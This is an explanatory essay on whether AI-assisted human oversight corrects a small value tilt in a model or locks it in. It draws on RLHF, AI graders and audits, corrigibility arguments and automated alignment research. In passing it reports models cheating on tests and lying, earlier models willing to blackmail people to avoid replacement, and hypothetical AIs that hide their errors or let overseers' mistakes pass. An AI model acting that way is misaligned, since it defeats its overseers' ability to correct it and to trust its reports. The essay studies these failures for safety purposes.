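# When AI helps humans oversee AI: does correction remove a value tilt or reinforce it?

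## How AI assistance enters human judgments of AI

Developers rely on human judgments to decide which behaviors to train into an AI model and which to train out. The people making these judgments increasingly get help from a second AI system, because the material has become too long or too technical for them to check alone. If the second system is slightly biased, its bias can pass into their judgments and then into the model they are supposed to correct.

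Suppose a company runs a chatbot for everyday advice, and a reviewer has to approve or reject the advice it gave one user. Over forty messages, she asked whether to lend her savings to her brother's business, and the chatbot ended by encouraging her. The reviewer reads a one-paragraph summary written by another AI model. It covers the financial risk well but gives only half a sentence to the pressure from her brother, which she had raised three times. The reviewer approves the advice, though he might have rejected it if he had read all forty messages. Nothing in the summary is false, and many people would consider it fair. But if the summarizer shortens its descriptions of this kind of harm in thousands of conversations, some close cases will move from rejection to approval, and hardly any will move the other way.

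A lean like this is a *tilt*, meaning a small, systematic departure from the intended values in a model's outputs or judgments that is visible only across many cases. The chatbot in the example is the *model under review*. The summarizer is the *assistant*, meaning any AI system that helps a person judge by summarizing, finding evidence, criticizing or proposing a verdict. The reviewer is the *overseer*, meaning the person or group whose judgment is meant to decide what gets corrected.

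### From a judgment to a changed model

A single approval changes very little, but developers collect many judgments and use them to retrain, adjust or reject the model under review. The judgments, labels or ratings used this way are called a *correction signal*. In the best-known procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a single score, until the answers people picked tend to score higher. They then train the original model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model rates answers in place of people during this last step because people could never rate all the answers generated.

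A tilt in reviewers' choices carries over into the reward model's scores. In the standard version, the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a person picks one over the other. Suppose many pairs of answers are equally good by the overseers' own standard, but in each pair answer A carries more of the harm that the summaries underplay and makes up for it elsewhere. Reviewers who read everything would split evenly, and the score difference would be zero. If the summaries shift the split to 52–48 in A's favor, the best-fitting difference becomes ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. Every answer of A's kind then gets a small bonus that no reviewer decided to give, and further training will optimize for it.

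The leading laboratories still have people compare AI answers. The AI company Anthropic engages workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models to find weaknesses, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the ways raters introduce systematic errors into a training signal even without AI. An AI assistant may well remove some of these errors while adding others, so a fair comparison is between judgments made with a tilted assistant and those that tired, hurried people would have made alone.

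### Why people need the help

Code is the agenda's example of work that is hard for people to judge, because a person reading a program often cannot tell whether it will run, let alone whether it does what its author claims. *Scalable oversight* is AISI's name for the problem of rewarding the right behavior when people cannot efficiently judge it. The term also covers methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge reliably unaided. Most of these methods try to break a hard judgment into easier ones that a person can be trusted to make.

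In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that supervision gets harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, especially given the speed and volume at which machines work. They conclude that developers of sufficiently powerful systems should not rely on human overseers alone, and should use AI to help with oversight. In their plan, developers first use this help to improve oversight, a step called "amplified oversight", and then use the improved oversight to guide the model's behavior. Any flaw in the AI's help therefore carries over into the signal used to correct the model.

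Reviewers can need AI help simply because there is too much material, even when each item is easy to judge. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. At five minutes a transcript, one person would need about 11,750 hours, or about six years of full-time work. The company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it used an AI agent to search.

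### Where a tilt gets in

A summary or selection of evidence tilts a judgment through what it leaves out, and the reader can't notice the omission without the missing evidence. The search of the 141,000 transcripts is a case of missing evidence, though not of tilted values. It found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the models had internet access. Anthropic found these only in August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Nothing suggests that the search was biased toward hiding anything. But the people who relied on its results in July had no sign that anything was missing, and they would have had none even if the omissions had followed a pattern.

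With a critique, the assistant points out flaws in an answer and the person decides how much they matter. The tilt lies in which flaws the assistant mentions. A critic might catch nearly every factual error but mention condescension only when it is glaring. Even if a reviewer checks each criticism and finds it correct, over many answers the correction signal will penalize factual errors more heavily, relative to condescension, than the overseers would have wanted.

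A verdict is the form of assistance that influences human judgment most directly, because the assistant proposes the judgment itself. A slight lean in the verdict changes the outcome only in close cases. To test for such a lean, Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of unacceptable behavior, telling it in one condition that Claude had produced them and in the other that a different leading model had. Mythos 5.1 scored the same transcripts about 0.1 points more leniently on a ten-point scale when told they were Claude's. A difference this small would change the result only for a transcript right at a cutoff. The method detects only leans that depend on the label, so it would miss a grader that was equally soft on flattery under both labels.

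Cutoffs are common, however. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the company assessed its later model Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator reviewed each audit transcript with tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model had treated the situation as a test and acted on that. The published figure, 43%, is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more. A judge slightly more inclined to give a 6 instead of a 5 would raise that percentage, though few people would dispute any single score.

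The three kinds of help often come mixed. In her talk *Scalable Oversight* (2024), Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind described one such system. Her team's assistant researches the claims in a model's response with a search tool and writes a report for human raters. The team then has to choose whether raters see a verdict, whether they see all the search results or only the cited ones, and perhaps whether they see opposing arguments for different verdicts. She said some of these presentations might be both more helpful and more leading. Her team wanted raters neither to ignore the assistant nor to let it decide for them, and experiments on human judges can test whether people manage that.

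### How laboratories use AI to judge AI

By 2026 AI was doing much of the rating and auditing at Anthropic, whose system card for Mythos 5.1 describes this work in unusual detail. During training, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, read samples of the new model's practice episodes, looked for cheating, such as fetching hidden answers from outside the task, and assessed whether the cheating had earned a reward. On a large family of coding tasks, it found rewarded cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for the earlier models in the comparison.

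After training, Anthropic ran an automated audit with about 4,100 sessions for each model it compared. In each session, an investigator model probed the model under review in simulated situations, starting from a list of about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it without the usual refusals served as investigators. Mythos 5 also scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. Some of these are close to factual, such as whether the model falsely claimed to have finished a task. Others are clearly about values, including warmth, condescension, support for a user's autonomy, "wise or prosocial behavior", and violations of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave.

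The audit produced more than 100,000 scores per model, covering several dozen dimensions over 4,100 sessions. Experts at the company read only hundreds of transcripts themselves, so most of what the audit produced must have reached people through another model's scores, if it reached them at all. The company uses the scores mainly to compare models. A judge that is equally harsh on every model doesn't change their order, but comparing models doesn't correct for a judge that gives higher scores to one model's particular manner.

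AI also checked the human write-up. Staff gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to many of the company's internal discussions and asked it whether a near-final draft of the alignment assessment misrepresented or omitted anything important. It judged the draft accurate but had reservations about "selection": two related incidents that the draft covered only in aggregate, one borderline audit result, and some known gaps missing from a list of blind spots. The staff broadly agreed and explained why they had left those things out. They knew the underlying record as well as the assistant did, so they were better placed to weigh its objections than most raters are. Anthropic's companion *Risk Report* (August 2026) also contains a review by Claude of the company's risk assessment.

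People reviewing training tasks without AI help still found that some tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen were rewarding it for guessing passwords. Anthropic notes that AI classifiers often cannot tell what counts as cheating in settings this complex. When the company reviewed all the tasks of this type, it found that around half encouraged cheating or made it possible, and it removed them from future training runs.

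In some work, the AI also does the adjusting. Anthropic has had Claude autonomously train other models to improve their results on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### Random error and tilt

Reviewers often make mistakes, but most do little lasting damage because they cancel out. Suppose the intended standard would approve exactly half of a large set of answers. If reviewers err independently and in no particular direction, the typical random error in their measured approval rate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the approval rate and n is the number of judgments. With p at one half, the error is 5 percentage points for 100 judgments, 0.5 points for 10,000, and 0.05 points for a million.

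Suppose the assistant's summaries raise approval by two points, from 50% to 52%. At 100 judgments, random error hides the shift. At 10,000 the shift is four times the random error, and at a million it is forty times, because more data reduces the random error but leaves the two-point shift unchanged. Nobody can detect the shift from the average alone, since 52% looks like an ordinary approval rate to anyone who doesn't know it should have been 50%.

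This limits how well some remedies can work. AISI proposes studying whether developers could pool the responses of many raters, or give more weight to confident ones. Pooling reduces mistakes that differ from person to person, but raters who all read summaries from the same assistant will miss whatever those summaries omit, and averaging their responses won't correct that. Weighting by confidence could make matters worse if clear, fluent summaries make people overconfident.

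Testing for outright failures has a similar limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Such tests can miss a tilt, because it need not produce any single judgment that anyone would call a failure.

### Correction as a safety strategy

This matters most for *correction-based safety*, the strategy of accepting that a model's values will start out slightly wrong and relying on repeated human correction to fix them. The strategy needs *corrigibility*, a system's disposition to accept and assist correction by its overseers. A corrigible model does not resist retraining, and it helps people find its faults. But corrigibility does not ensure that the corrections are right, so a perfectly corrigible model will follow tilted corrections as faithfully as accurate ones.

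A signal can be called tilted only relative to some standard. Here the standard is the judgment the overseers intend, but people disagree about whose judgment counts and how much information and reflection it should follow. Researchers mostly study tasks where this difficulty is smaller. Bridgers chose fact-checking partly because the truth there is arguably more objective than in judgments of preference or quality. Applying a result about facts to values therefore requires a separate argument.

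People disagree about where repeated correction leads when overseers form their judgments with help from an assistant that has a value tilt. According to the basin-of-attraction argument, correction still converges on the intended values, because a model that starts close enough to them helps people find and repair the remaining tilt. Others expect the model to settle on the tilted values, since each round of correction moves it toward judgments that already reflect the tilt. A third view is that the outcome depends on whether some part of the correction signal is independent of the tilt, as human judgments made without the assistant might be.

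## Why repeated correction might converge on the intended values

An AI system with slightly wrong values would normally prefer successors that share those values. Its errors would then persist from one version to the next, or grow as each version copied the last one imperfectly. In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) argued that a corrigible system is an exception. Even with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants, it knows that she would want that idea to be more accurate, so it has a reason to help correct itself.

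### Christiano's basin

The argument starts with an agent that chooses each action by what its overseer would prefer at the time. Suppose the agent underestimates how much she minds when a chatbot ignores family pressure on a user. If it helps design its successor, it will aim for one that fits her actual preferences rather than its own estimate of them, because it knows she would choose that. The successor starts with a smaller error and the same motive, so repeating the process can lead agents with quite different initial errors to the same values. These starting points form a *basin of attraction*, and developers would only need to get the first system somewhere inside it.

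Christiano thinks it is fairly easy to get an agent into the range where correction converges. An agent needs no detailed model of a person to predict that she wants it to turn off when she presses the off button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. He also thinks judging whether a plan would mislead someone is much easier than devising the deception, and he expects smarter systems to predict their overseers better. He contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values. Even a slight difference in values would then make the two adversaries, because each correction would leave the agent with less of what it wants.

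The same motive should limit gradual drift. When developers combine AI systems into a more powerful one, its values may shift. Christiano expects the combined system to keep trying to correct the shift unless it is large enough to destroy corrigibility. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because a small misstep need not lead to a fall.

This argument is strong when applied to a tilt. Christiano uses "corrigible" broadly, for a system that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, stay informed about what it does and clarify their own preferences. Such an assistant would help its overseers discover its tilt. The reviewer in the lending example would surely like to know if the summaries regularly play down family pressure, and an assistant that understands him even roughly can predict this. It might list the messages it left out,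 or suggest that he read some conversations in full. His corrections would then improve the next summaries, which would help him make better corrections later.

But this requires the assistant to recognize that he would want to know about the omission. Christiano's examples are stark, such as lying or ignoring an off button. It is a much subtler question whether half a sentence is enough for something the user raised three times, and the assistant would answer it with the same sense of proportion that led it to write only half a sentence. Even if it were entirely willing to report its faults, it could leave this one out because it didn't consider it a fault.

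Christiano calls the argument informal. He grants that some small changes to a system would still push it out of the basin, so developers need designs in which such changes are unlikely. He also warns that corrigibility learned through training does not protect against the ordinary failures of learned systems.

### Harms's almost-corrigible systems

In *0. CAST*, Max Harms (2024) bases a development strategy on a similar basin. Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target", and developers following the strategy would train an AI to be corrigible and give it no other goal.

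Unlike Christiano, Harms does not expect corrigibility to emerge from training a system to satisfy people's preferences. Such a system might overestimate how much people value happiness. Admitting this error would please its overseers, but the system would expect the correction to make future people less happy, so it has a reason to hide the error. A system whose only goal is corrigibility has no other goal competing with it. Harms also argues that corrigibility, unlike almost any other useful goal, gives a system no reason to protect that goal from change. He therefore expects almost-corrigible systems to help their developers make them fully corrigible.

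The argument depends on what "almost corrigible" means. An AI could follow every instruction but secretly be disposed to resist any attempt to make it value family loyalty less. It would behave corrigibly in nearly every test, yet resist the one correction it needs. Being almost corrigible therefore has to mean being willing to accept correction, and the share of tests a system passes is a poor guide to that. A tilt looks more hopeful in this respect, because an assistant that gives too little space to a certain harm may have no wish to keep doing so and would presumably change if asked.

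No one has shown experimentally that the basin exists. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) presents it as a hypothesis. In an October 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal.

Harms has also withdrawn his mathematical version of the idea. He had proposed that an AI should maximize a measure of its overseers' power, defined as one average minus another, where the subtracted average represents a person with no power. In 2025 he reported that an AI could raise its score by making the world terrible in exactly the cases where people's actions reflect their real values. This would lower the subtracted average without reducing the score elsewhere in the formula. Since people's actions usually do reflect their values, an AI that maximized this measure would be a disaster.

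Harms now also doubts the basin picture. Two systems can be almost equally corrigible but built very differently, so the last improvement might require a largely new design, and a change that big could move the system out of the basin. He still thinks corrigibility is a better target than human values. The informal argument never relied on the failed formula, but without that formula neither Christiano's version nor Harms's has a working mathematical treatment. Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, adds that developers will run out of visible errors before they reach the important ones, and that an AI built to Harms's plan would have an incentive to let its overseers make certain mistakes. Harms's safeguard is a strict preference against manipulating people, but it is unclear whether that would cover an AI that merely lets a mistake pass.

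### Learning from mostly wrong labels

Experiments with mislabeled data offer a different reason for optimism, one that does not depend on the system's motives. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to recognize handwritten digits from labels that were mostly wrong. For each correct label, they added 100 random labels. A random label is right one time in ten, so out of every 101 labels, about 11 were correct and about 10 named each of the wrong digits. The best network still classified 91% of new digits correctly.

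The random labels roughly cancel out, as reviewers' random mistakes do, leaving the correct labels with a small lead. But the network needs more data when more of the labels are random. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested unevenly spread errors. With 20 noisy labels for each correct one, they steered more and more of the errors toward particular wrong digits. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong digit was almost as common as the right one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe et al., 2022) later proved that certain networks can tolerate huge amounts of noise if every wrong label is equally likely.

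A network can learn digits from labels that are 89% wrong, but this is weak evidence for the hopeful view that a slight bias in mostly correct human ratings would do little harm to an AI trained on them. The result is hard to extend to values because every image of a digit has a correct label that people agree on. The larger problem is that the errors in these experiments were scattered. Even in the test with uneven errors, the wrong label could depend on which digit the image showed, but not on anything else about the image. A tilted assistant causes rating errors that depend on the content of the case and all lean in the same direction.

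Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 pieces of advice, 40 of which they should reject because of family pressure. The summaries play down the pressure, so reviewers approve 24 of the 40 (60%). They judge everything else correctly, so only 2.4% of all the labels are wrong, a much lower error rate than in the digit experiment. But most of the labels for this kind of case are wrong, so a network that can recognize such cases will learn to approve them, however much data it gets.

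A weaker tilt might not change which answer most reviewers prefer. Suppose 70% of fully informed reviewers would prefer the more cautious of two answers, and the summaries reduce this to 60%. A network that learns only which answer usually wins will still get it right, but a reward model also learns the size of the preference. Under the standard formula, the cautious answer's lead in score falls from ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Caution then counts for less than half as much against anything else that raises an answer's score. Noisy-label results are therefore more reassuring about learning clear verdicts of right and wrong than about training a model to maximize a score.

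Some good labels can help correct systematic errors. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*, studied corruption so severe that a network confidently predicts the wrong label, and showed that a small set of trusted labels makes training much more robust. They note that a few clean labels are often easy to get. Clean labels for value judgments may be harder to get, because labels from reviewers who read the assistant's summaries would contain the same errors as the rest. The trusted labels would have to come from unassisted judgment or another source that the tilt has not affected.

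### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, pointed out that even if the model under review comes to match its overseer perfectly, her own values may be a distorted version of those she would hold if she were not mistaken. She and the corrigible AI then form a larger agent with distorted values, much like the flawed agent at the start of Christiano's argument. Corrigibility brings the AI closer to her, but nothing in the argument makes her own values less distorted. Dai says that to conclude the arrangement is safe, one has to show or assume that there is also a basin of attraction around the right values.

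He describes several kinds of distortion. People can have the wrong values, for example by giving too much weight to the ideology of their time. They can also have bad preferences about how their values should develop. They may take no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, admire certainty more than doubt, or choose advisers who tell them what they already think. And they can make innocent mistakes in new situations, such as when they decide which AI systems to surround themselves with or how to treat messages an AI has optimized to persuade them.

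The objection is a problem for Christiano's argument whether or not a basin surrounds human values. If there is no basin, a corrigible AI may faithfully serve values that are wrong and stay wrong. If there is one, it would also help rival approaches, such as building an AI that learns human values and acts on them directly, so corrigibility loses much of its claimed advantage. Dai asked how to find out whether such a basin exists, and how sure AI developers need to be before proceeding.

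His argument assumes that people can be wrong about their own values, which some philosophers deny. The objection applies to a tilted assistant even without that assumption. The reviewer in the lending case may have excellent values, but he can still make a different judgment from the one he intends simply because he is missing information.

The total error in the model under review then has two parts: the gap between the model and the overseer's assisted judgments, and the gap between those judgments and the ones the overseer would have made with the full record. Correction trains the model on the assisted judgments, so it can shrink only the first gap. Closing the second requires someone to notice the omission, which could be the assistant itself, as Christiano might hope, or a person who reads the original material.

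A defender of Christiano can reply that each new AI system studies the same overseers directly, rather than its predecessor's opinion of them, so a long line of increasingly capable systems is unlikely to keep misreading them in the same way. This is a good reply if the overseers form their judgments independently of the AI systems. But if an assistant supplies their information, it has already influenced the judgments that every system studies, so the systems could easily all make the same mistake.

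Asked about this in an online discussion, Christiano said that a corrigible AI should answer to the user as she is now, since otherwise there would be no basin. He accepted that an AI can change the user's values, but wanted it to do so only in ways she would want. He did not expect any AI to eliminate moral error. But if the basin surrounds the overseer's current judgments, it moves when they do, so a model can stay at the bottom of it while drifting along with the overseer and the assistant.

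### Can inquiry correct itself?

Abram Demski, who researches the theory of rational agents, offered the main reply to Dai. He argued that it is harder to be wrong about broad principles of learning and reasoning than about particular questions of value. People and AI systems with reasonably good principles can look for mistakes using their current best idea of what a mistake is, see which principles work in practice, and improve them as they go. If they start well enough, they will remove errors faster than they add them. Demski guessed that a broad basin does exist for people who are careful in this way, though it may be wide in some directions and very thin in others.

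Dai doubted that people would be careful enough. In 2022 he gave what he called a generous estimate that three full-time researchers were studying how people should reason about philosophy and revise their values in relation to AI risk. He has since become more pessimistic about help from AI. In *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* (2025), he argues that an AI that reasons well about ethics should be unsure whether it should serve human intentions at all. Since that doubt makes the AI less aligned, training may suppress the reasoning behind it. He adds that a corrigible AI would often have to take "correction" from people who are wrong about very important matters.

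If the assistant also shapes the inquiry, Demski's reply holds for some errors and not for others. Suppose the assistant invents a message that the user never sent, or treats two identical cases differently. Anyone who checks the record will find a contradiction, and good principles of reasoning will lead people to fix it, so the basin of attraction may well be wide for errors like these. But a summary that gives too little room to one kind of harm doesn't contradict anything in the record, so checking for contradictions won't reveal the problem. An overseer with good principles might ask the assistant for the best case against her own verdict, but the assistant would write it with the same sense of what matters. She could repeat the exercise many times and grow more confident each time. To find this kind of error, she needs to include a step that the assistant does not control, such as reading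 in full a random sample of conversations.

Demski's later proposal has a similar weakness. In *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), he suggests training AI systems to recognize good reasoning and to trust feedback only to the extent that it came about legitimately, which excludes feedback that an AI obtained by manipulating people. He thinks this approach also needs a basin argument, and warns that ruling out many methods of manipulation while missing some could easily be catastrophic. Feedback based on tilted summaries would probably pass the test, because the assistant manipulates no one and the reviewers are sincere. One of the possible signs of good reasoning he lists is that several independent lines of reasoning reach the same conclusion. That sign could help, but ten reviewers who read the same summary would not count as ten independent lines.

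Capable AI systems might also tend toward good values whatever their overseers say. Harms does not expect this. He notes that people with unusual preferences rarely try to get rid of them and often make sacrifices to defend them. The safety researcher known as davidad takes the opposite view in a published *Dialogue* on whether goodness is a "natural abstraction", a concept that very different minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured. He argues that, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models went from mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. If he is right, a model might resist a tilt in its training signal. But his claim is hard to check from how models behave, because a model with a slight tilt would also give thoughtful and humane answers almost all the time.

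Another commenter on Dai's post granted that a basin exists but asked whether it has only one lowest point. A corrigible AI influences the society that raises the next generation of overseers, and their corrections influence the AI in turn. Steps that each seem reasonable at the time could lead to several different stable outcomes. An outcome is stable when nobody wants to correct it any more, so an end to corrections is weak evidence that the values are right. The same applies on a much smaller scale to a review team that no longer disagrees with its assistant.

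A more modest argument in the discussion is that corrigibility may leave people's mistaken values in place but avoids locking them in, whereas an AI that acts on its best guess about human values might make that guess permanent. Dai was not persuaded, because overseers who dislike criticism could lock in their own errors with a corrigible AI's help. He also thought developers might find it easier to spot such attitudes by inspecting what a value-learning AI had learned.

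This reply still holds up better than the others if the assistant is tilted, because it doesn't require the assistant to notice the tilt. A corrigible model that has learned the tilt will still let people remove it. If an auditor later reads 200 full conversations and finds that the summaries play down family pressure, the developers can fix the assistant, collect new judgments and retrain the model without it resisting. They can do this only if someone has kept the full conversations and decides to read them, and overseers used to the summaries may see no reason to.

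## Why repeated correction might settle on the tilt

Reviewers stop correcting a model when they no longer find anything wrong with it. If the assistant that helps them look has the same tilt as the model, they may reach that point while the tilt is still there. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The overseers cannot reliably judge the model under review without help.
2. The assistant that helps them leans the same way as the model.
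3. In some close cases, the overseers take over the assistant's lean.
4. Training makes the model more likely to do what the overseers approve.
5. Training therefore leaves the lean in place. The model, the assistant and the overseers now agree, and the overseers take this as a sign that correction has worked.

The first three premises are empirical, and each is a matter of degree. People can judge a short piece of advice without help, but not 100,000 audit scores. Even some optimists grant the first premise for the most capable systems. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post from March, says that AI has arguably outgrown reliable human supervision. The second premise is plausible when the assistant is an older model from the same developer, but how often two models make the same mistakes has to be measured. The third depends on how people use the help, since a reviewer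 who reads the whole conversation may ignore the summary. The fourth describes what training is for, but how much a small lean in the ratings changes the model is also an empirical question.

The conclusion also depends on the usually unstated premise that nothing else in the correction signal pushes against the tilt. The argument gives a reason for the tilt to persist, not for it to grow.

Unlike Wei Dai's objection, this argument does not depend on the overseers having distorted values, and nobody in it hides anything.

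### Running out of visible errors

Suppose a model has 100 recurring faults, reviewers can see 80 of them, and each round of correction fixes 90% of the visible faults that remain. After three rounds, almost all the visible faults are gone, but the other 20 are still there. Reviewers who count the faults they find will get 80, then 8, then about 1, and will naturally think the model is nearly free of faults.

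Jeremy Gillen expects corrigible AI to go this way. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, he imagines a shipbuilder who must promise that a new kind of cargo ship will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder can test the ship only on a lake, but he can run as many tests as he likes. The first ships leak or handle badly under load, and he fixes each problem. Soon the ship passes every test, but most of the work is still to come, because nothing on the lake resembles a storm or ten years of salt and minor collisions. The builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. For example, he has to estimate the worst stress that waves could cause and use that to work out how strong each part must be.

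Developers similarly test an AI system while it controls little, has learned little on the job and has not thought about how to improve itself. In Gillen's analogy, the storm comes after the system has helped run ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself with its engineers' approval. He thinks developers are worse off than the shipbuilder, because they have little theory linking training to behavior in situations far from those in training. The easiest way to remove a bad behavior is to train against examples of it, but nobody knows whether this also removes the cause. He doesn't think a cooperative AI helps much, because it too can only guess how it will behave after changes it has not yet gone through.

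Gillen is mainly concerned with errors that have not appeared yet, whereas a tilt is already present during testing. In the lending example, the family pressure is visible in the conversation. A more realistic test would not help people who learn its results through the same assistant. To find the evidence, they need to read the conversation themselves, but they don't need a theory of the conditions the assistant will face after testing.

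Training on human approval can also make the remaining errors harder to see. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a 2022 post that made an earlier version of this case, describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a manager's dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently. The post argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback likewise fixes some problems but also selects for behavior whose faults people systematically overlook, even when the model is far too weak to deceive anyone.

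Companies create such incentives all the time. According to the post, large organizations do hide problems, often until a disaster exposes them, and humanity has survived these incentives because wiping out a species is hard with twentieth-century technology. Only the first point matters for a tilt, because incentives can hide problems without anyone meaning to.

### How much each fix helps

Gillen agrees that every problem developers catch makes the system safer. Removing 80 faults out of 100 is a great improvement, and better tools for inspecting models might reveal some of the other 20. But he argues that the benefit soon levels off, so developers have to decide whether they can live with the faults that remain. He makes a considered guess at the remaining risk by listing flaws that would pass every available test and cause trouble later, then judging how plausible each one is. On this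 basis he considers the iterative path nearly certain to fail. He admits that someone who sets out to find flaws may come up with many far-fetched ones and overestimate the risk, although people who think mostly about the intended design may underestimate it.

Developers could also make each change slowly, testing and retraining the system as it takes on more research. Gillen doubts this would be enough, since a system that capable could recognize the tests and pass them, and retraining might again remove only the symptoms. He also doubts that reading the model's written reasoning would help, because a person with a bad habit has no thoughts about it until they notice it, and a model may be the same. This second objection applies well to a tilt, since a model that gives family pressure too little weight will probably write little about that pressure, and a reader looking for suspicious thoughts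 would find none.

One commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, in which the AI begins to notice a problem in itself and still wants to report it. Gillen accepted that this could happen, but thought most such changes would be abrupt, because people who realize that they don't endorse a habit usually realize it all at once. Another commenter pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, with long periods of doubt. Gillen called that a decent analogy, comparing the developers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early, and agreed that this can sometimes work. These exchanges concern an AI that discovers it wants something else. An assistant with a tilt may never have such doubts, so there may be no middle stage in which developers could catch the problem.

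Recent experience supports the claim that visible problems are corrected quickly. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that he was getting nervous in early 2025, when models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and lying. By November, audits showed much better behavior. In one family of tests, most of the earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid replacement. The rate of misbehavior on these tests fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's models after some fairly simple additions to their training. Leike calls the automated audits very imperfect, but other tests and users' impressions also suggested that behavior had improved.

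Leike nevertheless says that developers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test they can't see and don't fully trust. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, similarly argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the misaligned behavior developers have met so far is the easy kind, because people can readily confirm that it is misaligned. A tilt can be hard to confirm even in text that everyone understands.

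The best evidence on how far visible errors can be fixed automatically comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program. AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and social bias. For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small open model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The leading method for each failure also improved the score on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to larger models. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full training.

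This counts against the strongest reading of Gillen's argument, that patches only teach a model to pass the tests it trained for. But someone had already named and measured each of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark.

Their safeguards also show how a small tilt can go undetected. They rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, including instruction-following, which they tested on 200 prompts. With so few prompts, the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for the chosen method on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, yet every method passed. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, ten falls in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries. The ten runs were not fully independent, because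 they used only five different starting models, but together they are still much stronger evidence of a decline than any single result. The decline was in ability rather than values, but a check applied to one case at a time would miss a tilt in values for the same reason.

### When AI does the safety research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from everyday reviewing to safety research. It starts from a plan, proposed by several researchers, in which developers use today's AI agents to study how to align the next generation. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their own successors.

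The authors, who work at AISI, assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming or sabotaging it. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next generation, because then the developers would at least know they had failed. They worry about a third outcome, in which the research looks convincing but contains unnoticed errors, and persuades the developers to deploy a dangerous system.

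Such errors are most likely on what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus. Human judgment is systematically flawed on the hard ones, such as deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a model's behavior in the world. Even routine work involves such decisions. An agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses must choose which behaviors to look for, how to interpret what it finds and how to present it. If developers train agents on flawed human ratings of this work, the agents learn the flaws, and people reviewing the results are likely to miss the same errors again.

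Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI mistakes in research to be harder to spot than human ones. Training for human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers tend not to notice. Other errors may be so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model what the test is for. Agents that share weights, training and data are also more likely to make the same mistakes. Agents also produce so much research that the connections between results become hard to trace, and reviewers have to hurry. Finally, the methods for aligning a superhuman system may depend on arguments that no person can follow or check for errors.

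The pressure toward human approval and the shared training matter most for a tilt. Strange mistakes matter less, because a summary that slightly underplays a harm could pass for the work of a busy human editor. The effects could also spread, because once agents design the measures of alignment themselves, a measure's flaws will carry over into all later research that optimizes for it.

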